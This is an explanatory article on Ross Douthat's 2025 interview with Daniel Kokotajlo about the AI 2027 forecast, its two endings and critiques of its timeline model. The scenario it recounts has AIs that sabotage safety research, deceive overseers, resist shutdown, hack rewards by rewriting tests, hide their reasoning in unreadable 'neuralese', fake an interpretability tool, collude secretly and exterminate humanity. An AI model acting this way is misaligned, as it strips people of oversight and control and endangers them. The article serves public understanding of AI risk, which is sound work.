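# Ross Douthat's 2025 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about the AI 2027 scenario

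## The forecast published in April 2025

On 15 May 2025 the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times* released *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). In it, the columnist Ross Douthat questioned Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, about a forecast named AI 2027. In the forecast, AI surpasses people at every mental task within about three years, and in one of the two endings it then exterminates humanity. The interview brought the forecast to a general newspaper audience. Vice President JD Vance also read the forecast, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

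### The two men

Kokotajlo trained as a philosopher and made his name as a forecaster with a blog post. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 looks like*, a future history. He wrote an account of 2022, then wrote each following year through 2026 as if the earlier ones had come true. He foresaw AI models that reason in written steps, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. The blogger Scott Alexander lists some of his misses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not come.

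*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the post's predictions and counts 19 as totally correct. The share falls over time, from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024. This is an impressive record for something written in 2021, but it also suggests that even a good forecast of this kind quickly becomes less accurate.

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the post, and he did not publish the sequel he had promised on 2027 and beyond while he worked there. He left in 2024. He told Douthat that he did not think the company was on track to control superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at every cognitive task) or to put it under democratic control. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, and wrote the sequel there.

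Douthat is a conservative and a Catholic who writes about politics and religion for the Times. Earlier in 2025 he discussed his book *Believe: Why Everyone Should Be Religious* with the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Ross Douthat on Why Religion Makes More Sense Than You Think* (2025). He is not an AI researcher, but he follows the politics of regulation closely.

### How the authors wrote it, and what "2027" means

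Kokotajlo published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025 with four co-authors. Eli Lifland is a top-ranked competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. The fourth, Scott Alexander, rewrote the team's material as a story. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wrote the scenario because they knew of no good one that tried to follow events all the way through.

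Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues say they wrote *AI 2027* (2025) one period at a time, in order, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games about how events might unfold) and took comments from more than 100 people. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario relies on extrapolated trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They acknowledge that they are guessing after that, and they thought the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster.

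The year in the title AI 2027 was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 25% in 2027, 12% in 2028 and 8% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over the decades after. The mode is 2027, even though the forecaster sees a 65% chance that superintelligence won't arrive by the end of that year. The cumulative probability reaches 47% by the end of 2028 and passes 50% in 2029, which is the median.

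Astral Codex Ten puts Kokotajlo's actual median forecast at 2028 by the time of publication (he told Douthat much the same) and other team members' medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four in five of the futures they imagined. Many readers missed this, and the team was partly to blame. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* concedes that the team had not reported its old medians very prominently.

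### From agents to superintelligence

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors trail it by three to nine months. In 2025 the industry sells unreliable and expensive AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as ordering a meal or changing software. OpenBrain concentrates on agents that help with AI research, since each gain there speeds up the next. This has little effect on the wider economy at first. By the end of 2026 the stock market has risen 30% in a year, junior programmers are struggling, and 10,000 people have marched against AI in Washington.

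The turning point in AI 2027 comes in March 2027 with Agent-3, a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that does the work of the best human programmers faster and more cheaply. AI 2027 bases this date partly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of software task an AI can complete. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. If the doubling kept getting faster, by March 2027 AIs would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person years. Critics later found faults in the model behind the date.

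Once coding is automated, the remaining skill to automate is "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth running. OpenBrain trains its AIs on that too, and by September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. This is the intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration that follows once AI systems do the research that improves AI. *AI 2027* gives a figure for each stage, called the AI R&D progress multiplier. The last figure below comes from its *Summary*.

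| Date in the scenario | System | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Well-specified coding problems, under close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches top experts at running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | Does most of the research; few staff still add anything | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Outdoes every human at AI research | 50 |
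| December 2027 (race ending) | Agent-5 | Superintelligence | 2,000 |

A multiplier of 10 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one month as it would in ten months without AI help. But algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which still grows at the ordinary pace. Averaging the two gives (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 months of overall progress per calendar month, which AI 2027 rounds to five. A high multiplier also doesn't last forever. If human researchers would reach diminishing returns after five to ten years, researchers working 100 times faster would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

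AI 2027 already accounts for the objection that experiments take time no matter how clever the experimenter is. In the scenario, OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 equal 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up thirtyfold, but they only quadruple the pace of research because the company runs short of computing power and good ideas about how to use it. Fourfold may not be the right figure, and AI 2027 calls its estimates highly uncertain.

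### How an AI could come to fake its goals

In a document called the Spec, OpenBrain instructs its AIs to help users, obey the law and be honest. But engineers can't write goals directly into a neural network. They can only reward good behavior and hope the AI develops the right motive. Kokotajlo compared this, in his conversation with Douthat, to a call-center worker who appears to want to solve the caller's problem but may care more about protecting himself, depending on how the employer sets pay.

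Training an AI to be honest works when graders can check whether it is telling the truth, as with a well-defined technical result. On harder questions, they cannot tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest, so they reward both. An AI that values honesty then behaves the same as one that values high marks. In AI 2027, fabricated data and flattering half-truths become rarer during Agent-3's training, but the staff cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

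This gap between the goals developers meant an AI to have and the goals it acts on is called misalignment, and in AI 2027 it widens with each generation. Agent-2 is mostly aligned. Agent-3 wants to look good to its overseers but does not plot against them. Agent-4 is trained far more intensely on difficult tasks and develops drives to do research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It treats the Spec roughly as a chief executive treats tiresome regulations, and it knows that OpenBrain would object.

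One technical change makes the deception much harder to catch. Today's models reason largely in text, which people can read. In the scenario, OpenBrain lets its AIs pass themselves long strings of numbers instead, starting in March 2027. AI 2027 calls this "neuralese". It carries perhaps a thousand times more information than text, and humans cannot follow it. AI 2027 says that if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". It adds that researchers have no consensus on what goals such systems would develop, and that the scenario uses one hypothesis to be concrete.

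### The vote

In AI 2027, competition with China is the reason nobody wants to stop developing AI. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and its government pools the country's AI research under one company, DeepCent. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and by September DeepCent is two months behind the leading US company.

That month OpenBrain's researchers find that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as though it had been spending effort on quiet sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and takeover, though none of this evidence is proof. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, the public is furious, and the White House installs an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The committee must decide whether to keep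 using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 in favor in one ending and 6–4 against in the other.

In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the Spec. Agent-5 gains power by giving officials excellent advice and trading favors, and it keeps alarming evidence from the committee. China's leader, frightened by his own experts, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause, but the President believes he is winning and refuses. AI 2027 gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

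In 2028 people lose their jobs but live well on generous government support. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart each persuade their own military that the other side is building terrible weapons. Both countries open special economic zones where AIs direct the construction of robot factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two AIs broker a peace under which both countries will switch to a joint successor, Consensus-1. It is supposedly built to care about everyone but is really a bargain between two misaligned AIs. For a while, most diseases can be cured and nobody is poor. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons because it needs the land. They kill most people within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors. Consensus-1 stores scans of human brains and spreads into space. It leaves some bioengineered creatures on Earth, related to humans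 as corgis are to wolves, that sit in offices and approve of its work.

In the **slowdown ending**, the six vote to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside safety researchers. The researchers question isolated copies about their past work, catch them in contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is weaker, multiplying research speed by 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it reasons in English, so the researchers can read its thoughts and learn from them how to train Safer-2, which is aligned. Meanwhile, the President uses emergency powers to merge five rival American projects into OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

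Relations with China hardly improve. Diplomats discuss a pause but reach no agreement, and the President later rejects a compromise in favor of winning outright. Safer-4, a superintelligence that researchers cannot fully check, arrives in April 2028. In July the Chinese AI secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and agrees to betray China for a share of the resources of space. The public sees a peace treaty, and the Vice President wins the November election. Robots, a basic income, and enormous inequality follow. Around 2030 AI-assisted protests overthrow the Chinese Communist Party, most countries join a world government under American control, and people begin to settle the solar system.

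Even in this happier ending, the Oversight Committee controls the superintelligence. By now the committee consists of five to ten technology executives and as many officials, including the President. It chooses to keep the 2028 election mostly fair. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it could plausibly either surrender its power to Congress and the public afterwards or entrench itself indefinitely.

### A prediction, not a plan

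The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most likely to them, then added the other ending to show how humans might keep control from the same starting point. They recommend neither. They think slowing down is the better choice at the vote, but they reject many of the later decisions in that branch and consider its technical assumptions optimistic. Kokotajlo likewise told Douthat that the course of events he had described was "quite bad for humanity". The group made its own recommendation in July 2026, when it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios.

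## The interview of May 2025: Douthat's doubts and Kokotajlo's answers

Douthat questioned Kokotajlo for just under an hour. He accepted much of the forecast for the sake of argument and pressed Kokotajlo on the points where landowners, customers, voters and regulators could obstruct even clever software. Kokotajlo agreed with him surprisingly often, and in several answers he granted the objection but argued that it changed little.

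Kokotajlo began by saying that 2028 now seemed more likely to him than the 2027 in his scenario's title. He presented this as good news, and Douthat welcomed the extra year. The podcaster Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that by November 2026 Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027 after all.

### Jobs and handouts

Kokotajlo expected programmers to lose their jobs early because the AI companies were concentrating on coding, but he thought most other jobs would be safe at that point. Douthat added that they would be safe "for 18 months," and Kokotajlo agreed.

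Douthat then asked how mass unemployment could make a society richer. Kokotajlo answered that a company replaces a worker when AI does the job better, faster and more cheaply, which hurts the worker but benefits the employer. When this happens across the whole economy, he said, costs fall, businesses cut their prices, and output booms. Douthat pointed out that in the usual economic story the savings also pay for new jobs, and the people in those jobs buy the cheaper goods. He couldn't see many new jobs here. Kokotajlo replied that AI differs from earlier automation because artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do any mental work a person can) could also do whatever new work people might move to.

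Kokotajlo's reply holds if AI can do every job and there is enough of it to do them all. In *AI 2027*, neither condition is met at first. In the race ending, many displaced workers move to the new factory zones for "eye-popping salaries" and take instructions from the AI through phones and augmented-reality glasses. In the slowdown ending, there are too few early robots to take everybody's job, and the Pentagon has priority in getting them. The scenario includes a boom in human manual work, which hardly came up in the interview.

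Kokotajlo imagined that people would protest once they lost their jobs, and that companies and governments would buy them off with handouts. Douthat thought a universal basic income could be quite large, since the companies would be making so much money. It is less clear whether anyone would have a reason to keep paying it, a problem Kokotajlo himself raised later.

### How fast the factories could follow

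Douthat had just watched a video of advanced robots struggling to open a refrigerator door. Kokotajlo said most people picture human engineers slowly improving one robot after another, but he pictures superintelligences doing the engineering and learning more from each real-world trial. He said plumbers and electricians would then lose their jobs too.

Douthat was willing to believe that AI could design a robot plumber, but he doubted that factories could start producing it quickly. He had written about American zoning disputes, and he argued that a factory needs land and supply chains, which humans would still control. He bet that it would take five to ten years to get from the best design to mass production. Kokotajlo called that reasonable but guessed that the process would be substantially faster.

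Part of Kokotajlo's case was political. In his example, the President's AI advisers tell him, with excellent research to back them up, that they can transform the economy in one year if he cuts red tape and in ten if he doesn't, while China is racing ahead. Kokotajlo thought any president would listen. The government would then open the scenario's special economic zones, waive regulations there, and help the AI company find money, materials and workers, despite protests.

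The rest of his case concerned how quickly factories could be converted. In the Second World War, the United States turned car factories into bomber factories within a couple of years. Kokotajlo argued that superintelligent managers might turn car factories into robot factories in six months. *AI 2027* estimates that converting a tenth of American car factories, which together make about a million cars a month, might yield 100,000 robots a month, if a robot takes up about as much capacity as a car. The robots would then help to build more factories.

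To judge how quickly this could compound, AI 2027 compares a car plant's weight with its annual output. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The plant itself probably weighs well under a million tons, so it probably produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Based on this comparison, the scenario's guess is that a fully robotic economy could double in under a year, while today's economy takes about twenty years.

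The comparison is too favorable to the robots, because a car plant buys its steel, batteries and chips. An economy that reproduced itself would also have to build the mines and the chip plants. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect it to rely on human suppliers at first, so Douthat's doubt about supply chains would still apply at that stage. The wartime precedent is also imperfect, because Ford built its large bomber plant in Michigan from scratch between 1940 and 1942 rather than converting an existing factory.

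Even so, the war supports Kokotajlo on Douthat's main concern, because it showed that land and permits don't hold up a government that is determined enough. American companies made fewer than 3,000 military aircraft in 1939 and a total of about 300,000 by the end of the war. Five to ten years is a fair guess for peacetime, but Kokotajlo's figure assumes that Washington would treat building robots as a war effort.

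### The race with China, and whether slowness helps

Kokotajlo expected that determination to come from rivalry with China. He asked Douthat to suppose that both countries have superintelligence, but one keeps it locked up while the other uses it in its economy and military. After about a year, the second country would have the best and cheapest products. It would also have weapons that could crush the other's military, perhaps including lasers that could shoot down nuclear missiles. Douthat compared this to the darkest days of the Cold War, when each side feared a first strike, and thought it reasonable that such a fast race would bring that fear back.

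The argument depends on the industrial speed that Douthat had just questioned. If new weapons take ten years to build, a country that waits six months loses little, and both governments have years to bargain.

Yet when Douthat returned to the subject near the end, Kokotajlo said that five years instead of one made little political difference. He described a coalition of the White House, the companies and the superintelligences in which everyone believes things are going well because the AIs are lying to them. He conceded that five years of that is better than one, "but how would you turn the situation around?" Douthat did not answer and moved on to his last question.

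*AI 2027* suggests one reason a slower pace would matter. At the end of 2027 Agent-5, the superintelligence in the race ending, could plausibly stage a coup, but it holds back because people could probably still shut it down. The longer the robot factories take, the longer people can do so. Five years would also include at least one presidential election and give outside researchers more time to look for evidence. The extra time would help against an AI like Agent-4, whose isolated copies contradict one another under questioning, but not against one that deceived people perfectly. Kokotajlo's reply to the slowness objection therefore depends on his assumption that nobody would catch the AIs.

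### Customers, and what intelligence can achieve

Douthat had two other reasons to expect slower change. He argued that fixing a toilet is a hard task that many people are good at, so a robot plumber might never be much better than a human one, and customers might prefer the human. He also said he would keep hiring a human research assistant even though the best AI models might already be better in some ways. If AI isn't "immediately 200 percent better", this sort of stubbornness could slow AI down in many parts of life.

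Kokotajlo answered only that this was hard to predict, that he still guessed things would go about as fast as in the scenario, and that everyone would find out when the time came. A better reply would have been that the scenario hardly depends on households. In *AI 2027*, most of the new robots go to factories and construction sites, many others are weapons, and most new manufacturing capacity goes into building more capacity. Douthat's point is a good reason to think that some human jobs would last, but a much weaker reason to think that an AI couldn't take power.

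Douthat also raised a related doubt, that every scenario of this kind assumes a sufficiently intelligent AI could do almost anything. An AI that is slightly better than an advertising agency at selling Coca-Cola, he argued, doesn't thereby control a democracy. Kokotajlo completely agreed. He said one has to go case by case, assuming that the AI beats the best humans at some skill and then asking how much real power that skill would bring. He gave the factory conversions as an example.

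To persuade officials, Agent-5 relies on ordinary lobbying and on a story that many of them already believe. *AI 2027* doesn't assume that a superintelligence could talk anybody into anything. Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

That understates what the plot requires. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for inspecting its own thoughts, which no lobbyist could do. The tool gives correct results in every test and then falsely reports that the thoughts are harmless. Case-by-case reasoning is also weak when the cases form a chain. If a takeover needs ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance of working, all ten work only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). But a very capable AI might find another route when a step failed, so the true figure could be much higher.

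### Lies, mistakes and consciousness

Kokotajlo's case rests on deception by AI, and Douthat wondered whether people were mistaking incompetence for deception. Chatbots make things up, or "hallucinate", and the Times had recently reported that newer models seemed to be better at math or physics but hallucinated more. Douthat said that in his optimistic moods he took this as a sign of trade-offs that might limit how far AI could go.

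Kokotajlo replied that most hallucinations are just mistakes. He reserved the word "lie" for cases with evidence that the AI knew a statement was false and made it anyway, and he said such cases were already turning up. This separates error from deceit, but it doesn't settle whether trade-offs will slow progress. He conceded only that the path to superintelligence wouldn't be smooth.

Kokotajlo was most interested in the obstacle of reward hacking, in which an AI exploits the way people grade it instead of doing what they want. For example, a programming AI might rewrite the tests its code is supposed to pass. He found it encouraging that this was already happening, because the misaligned AIs in his scenario arise in the same way and companies now had a couple of years to work on the problem while the harm was small. He wanted to see whether their fixes would solve the problem or only hide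 it.

It would be hard to tell what goals an AI has. Kokotajlo said a neural network probably has no single "goal slot" to inspect, and even an honest AI might not understand its own motives. Some AIs also behave differently when they think they are being tested. Reward hacking is good evidence that training can produce behavior nobody asked for, but weaker evidence that an AI will form a long-term plan to gain power, which the race ending requires.

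Douthat thought it might matter whether such an AI was conscious, though he had noticed that AI researchers tend to say consciousness doesn't matter and then return to it. An AI that could stand outside its own thinking might stop hallucinating. A conscious AI also seemed to him more likely to form a view of its cosmic destiny and wipe people out than one that pursued research for its own sake.

Kokotajlo, who had studied philosophy, distinguished behavior from experience. He said future AIs will plan, react and pursue goals, and that people rely on much the same kind of evidence when they argue about whether fish or dogs are conscious. He treated whether an AI really feels anything as a separate question. He thought most philosophers would say it probably does, but admitted that this was controversial. If consciousness means the ability to reflect on how one might be wrong, he said, companies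 will produce it without trying, because being really good at difficult tasks requires it.

Douthat objected that this relies on consciousness emerging in a way nobody understands. Kokotajlo accepted that. Companies train these systems rather than build them, so an ability can appear before anyone can explain it. That is enough for the forecast, because the danger comes from what an AI does, regardless of what it feels. The scenario also addresses Douthat's worry about destiny, though neither man mentioned this. The AI in *AI 2027* needs no vision of destiny to exterminate humanity, because people are in its way.

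### Who would command the AIs

Douthat said that a world in which almost nobody worked would be pretty weird even if the AIs stayed obedient. Kokotajlo answered with the "intelligence curse", named after the "resource curse" of countries that live off oil or minerals. Drago and Laine (2025) had published a series of essays called *The Intelligence Curse* the month before.

The idea is that even dictators have some reason to look after the public, because repressing people too harshly wrecks the economy, drives them abroad, and makes the country lose power to freer ones. Kokotajlo expected this reason to disappear, probably within ten years, once superintelligences and robots supplied effectively all the wealth and military force. Anyone living on a handout would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

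The record of oil states is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it shares the money widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned large oil revenues under autocrats, but Oman built good public services while most people in Equatorial Guinea stayed poor. Wealth that doesn't depend on workers makes it easier for a government to neglect its people, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Kokotajlo's version is harsher in one respect, because an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials.

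Douthat expected AI experts to become almost a priestly caste, working with a few powerful people in Washington. Kokotajlo expected something worse, with power going to whoever owned and commanded the AIs rather than to those who understood them. He thought there might be one to three "armies" of superintelligences, each of which, under current arrangements, would answer to the chief executive of the company that built it. He expected the White House to insist on a share of that control before long, which would produce something like an oligarchy.

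But Kokotajlo did not think democracy was doomed. In many countries whoever controls the army controls the state, but American law and institutions limit what anyone can do with the US Army. He proposed similar limits for AI. A democratic body would decide what goals and values the AIs could have, and the public, or at least Congress, would be able to see what the AIs were doing.

This is the most constructive proposal in the interview, but robots, unlike soldiers, would refuse an order to overthrow the government only if someone had trained them to. *AI 2027* itself describes how a chief executive with authority over one generation of AIs could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, which "would probably not even be illegal". The law would have to change before the AIs became that capable. The slowdown ending includes a small working version of the visibility Kokotajlo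 wanted, in which every member of the committee in charge can read every other member's conversations with the AI.

Douthat also asked what the heads of the AI companies were hoping for. Kokotajlo hedged and warned against taking their words at face value, but said that they had discussed both dictatorship and loss of control for years. He cited emails released in lawsuits involving OpenAI, in which the founders worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of rival DeepMind, might become a dictator through AGI. *AI 2027* quotes one in which co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned Elon Musk and Sam Altman against a structure that would make such a dictatorship possible at OpenAI as well. The emails show that the founders took the danger seriously, but not that any of them wanted the power.

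Douthat suspected something stranger and brought up a 2017 blog post in which Altman imagined people merging with machines. Kokotajlo said that hope was not particularly common, and that far more people in the industry expected AIs to run everything while humans sat back and sipped margaritas. When Douthat said that some of them seemed to think it prejudiced to care too much about human survival, Kokotajlo agreed that such people existed, but neither man estimated how many.

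### Regulation after a disaster

Douthat thought that governments are very bad at acting against dangers they haven't yet experienced on a large scale, and that papers and arguments don't move them. He concluded that people who want AI slowed down should perhaps hope for an accident in which an AI in charge of a safety system makes a mistake, many people die, and the public demands rules.

Kokotajlo stopped short of hoping for deaths, but he agreed that people regulate much better after harsh experience. This frightened him because with superintelligence, "by the time it's already happened, it's too late." Smaller warnings, such as chatbots caught lying, help researchers but don't alarm politicians, because nobody dies from them.

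The two men were talking about different disasters. The kind of accident Douthat had in mind might lead to rules about reliability, such as more testing before anyone puts an AI in charge of a power station. An AI that was hiding its goals could pass those tests. The accident could still help indirectly, by creating a regulator with the power to stop a company. Kokotajlo assumed in his reply that a hostile AI would wait until it was sure to win. If it tried too early and failed, governments would gain the experience they lacked.

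In *AI 2027* itself, politics works a little better than either man suggested in the interview, because the leaked memo leads to government oversight before anyone has died. Later in the race ending, though, the absence of a disaster has the effect Douthat feared. People remember earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons and market crashes that never came, and they stop listening to new ones.

### Children and the purpose of life

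Douthat ended by asking Kokotajlo, who has children, how he would educate them for a world where human work no longer mattered much. Kokotajlo said he was answering off the top of his head and would stand by these thoughts less firmly than the rest. He said that earning a living would no longer be the aim of an upbringing, and that adults would do things for fun, rather like playing video games, "if people are around at all". He would try to raise good people with wisdom and virtue, because those are good in themselves.

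When Kokotajlo asked him the same question, Douthat said he had a religious answer but would save it for another conversation. For the time being he offered *Star Trek*, a future without scarcity in which people keep some mastery over their technology and explore other worlds. He wanted humans to stay in charge of that exploration. Kokotajlo liked the idea of going to space once poverty, disease and war were over, but in his best case humans would only give the order. The AIs would do the designing and planning, he said, because people would mess things up if they tried to do it themselves.

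Neither man gave ordinary citizens any practical advice. They did not discuss what jobs to train for, how to save, whom to vote for or what to ask of elected representatives. Kokotajlo came closest when he said that everyone should spend the next few years thinking about whether the companies' fixes for misbehaving AIs really work.

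## Reception and criticism in 2025

Douthat only half believed the forecast, but the day after the episode came out he gave three reasons for taking Kokotajlo seriously. He wrote in his newsletter *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (2025) that he was not moving his family to a bunker in Alaska. First, however, AI had repeatedly beaten expectations, so aggressive forecasts, including Kokotajlo's from 2021, had been better guides than cautious ones. Second, slower progress would still bring milder versions of the same problems: a growing sense that people are obsolete, and the risk of some great disaster. Third, many of the rich and powerful people running the AI industry hold these visions themselves, as a fear, a hope or both.

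Only the track record is relevant to whether the forecast is right. The point about slower progress would still hold if AI 2027 were wrong by twenty years. Douthat noted that the beliefs of AI executives matter even if the executives are deluded.

In *AI #117* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed Kokotajlo's remark about humans sipping margaritas while AIs do the work. He agreed that nobody should count on that future, but he wasn't worried about how people would find meaning in it, because a superintelligence that really served them could help with that too.

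### The Vice President's answer

Douthat interviewed JD Vance at the American embassy in Rome for an episode released on 21 May. They talked mostly about immigration and religion, and Catholic World Report's *In new interview JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025) has only a short passage on AI. Mowshowitz reprinted the AI exchange at length.

Vance began with jobs, where he expected fairly slow change. He said new technology usually makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. He said there are more bank tellers today than when the cash machine arrived, and he thought truck drivers might end up safer, better rested and better paid. Mowshowitz couldn't see why companies would employ as many drivers once trucks drove themselves. He also made the objection Kokotajlo had made to Douthat, that the argument fails once AI can do the new jobs too.

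Vance worried more about teenagers who prefer chatbots to each other, and about a world without cybersecurity, where no bank account is safe. He then said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", but had not listened to the podcast. Douthat replied that Vance had got the gist.

Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and mentioned the arms race as an obstacle. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused and China did not, he said, "we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He also said that the American government was not equipped to give full moral leadership on AI, that the Catholic Church was, and that he hoped Pope Leo would provide it.

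SE Gyges, a pseudonymous critic of AI 2027, took Vance's comments as proof that the scenario had backfired. Gyges argued that the thriller about China distracts readers from the warning about safety, and that a politician who has to choose between pausing and beating China will always choose to beat China. Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by the comments. He understood them to mean that Vance might accept a pause if it were necessary and China joined in, and he thought this was a reasonable starting position.

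The scenario can't have given Vance the idea of an AI race. In February 2025, two months before it came out, he told a summit in Paris that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports. By May he was at least willing to leave open the question of a pause. Nobody has shown that reading AI 2027 caused the change, and in his answer he admitted uncertainty but did not commit to a policy.

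It would also be odd if Vance drew this worry from the story, because in the race ending China's leader asks for a pause and the American President refuses. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later worked on the problem Vance had raised. On a Lawfare podcast, they discussed a plan in which both countries would be extremely open about their AI research, so that neither had to guess whether the other was racing.

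### The timeline model

The most detailed criticism of AI 2027 addressed one of its technical appendices, which forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined that appendix's calculations and computer code. titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI. He had planned to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, but it kept spreading. By the AI 2027 team's count, nearly a million people visited the forecast's website within weeks.

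The simpler of the two models relies on METR's measurements of time horizons. METR times skilled humans on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI, and estimates the length of task at which the AI succeeds, say, 80% of the time. In early 2025 the longest time horizon was about 15 minutes. A forecaster then chooses the time horizon that would qualify an AI as a superhuman coder and extends the trend to estimate when AI will reach it. Eli Lifland chose ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

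The date also depends on the shape of the curve. Every doubling takes equally long in exponential growth, but in the superexponential growth that the team used, each takes 10% less time than the one before. The table starts both curves at 15 minutes, assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and counts 2,000 working hours as a year.

| Doublings | Time horizon reached | Exponential | Superexponential |
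|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 10 | About 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 16 | About 8 years | 72 months | 37 months |
| 30 | About 134,000 years | 135 months | 43 months |
| Unlimited | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

The superexponential curve reaches infinity in a finite time because each step is 10% shorter than the last, so the steps add up to 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. Counting from April 2025, that is January 2029, after which the formula breaks down. When titotal used the formula to calculate the time horizon in 2030, the result was a negative number with an imaginary part.

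The starting time horizon doesn't appear in that sum, so an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would reach an infinite time horizon on the same day as a more capable one. A Reddit user cut the starting point in the team's full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

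titotal also showed how little the data could settle. He fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points, and they matched about equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a time horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, which put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

Some of the problems titotal found were plain errors. The model included a speedup from AI's help with research. When he ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated the speedup from AI at 3% to 30%. A graph the team had shared widely also turned out not to come from the model.

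The team paid titotal $500 and replied in full in December with the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). They traced the backwards result to a bug, and fixing it moved the forecast for a superhuman coder about nine months later. Together, the corrections, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median in Lifland's version of the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The team also apologized for a bug in the graph, which had come from a simplified formula.

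The AI 2027 forecasters kept the superexponential curve, which they had given 45% of the weight and now thought deserved more. They mainly argued, as METR's researchers had, that an AI able to do every task a human expert can, however long, has an infinite time horizon by definition. If such an AI ever arrives, the trend must at some point rise faster than any exponential. They also argued that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, so an AI that learned to handle very long tasks would soon handle even longer ones.

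titotal doubted that long tasks are so alike. An amateur can do a week's programming by following tutorials, he wrote, but a year-long project needs somebody with years of experience, and AIs have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

The argument from infinity is sound, but it doesn't establish when the curve starts to bend, which could be in 2025 or just before the end. The team accepted that the recent speedup in METR's data was weak evidence. They answered the nanosecond objection by saying that a less capable AI should also start with a longer doubling time. That is reasonable, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on the length of the first doubling. Using METR's long-run figure of seven months instead of 4.5 moves the date when the curve reaches infinity from January 2029 to early 2031.

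OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 26 minutes in August 2025, but this new data point didn't help much. The team had used the 15 minutes reached by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as their starting point. Measured from Claude's release in February, the doubling time is about seven months, in line with the old trend. The team also measured from the publication of their model at the start of April and got four months, but they seem to have miscounted, since the gap to August is a little over four months, which gives a doubling time of about five.

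The models' errors do not show that 2027 was impossible. The team had settled on the date using rougher arguments and built the models alongside the story, so the errors damaged the forecast's appearance of rigor more than the team's actual reasons for choosing 2027.

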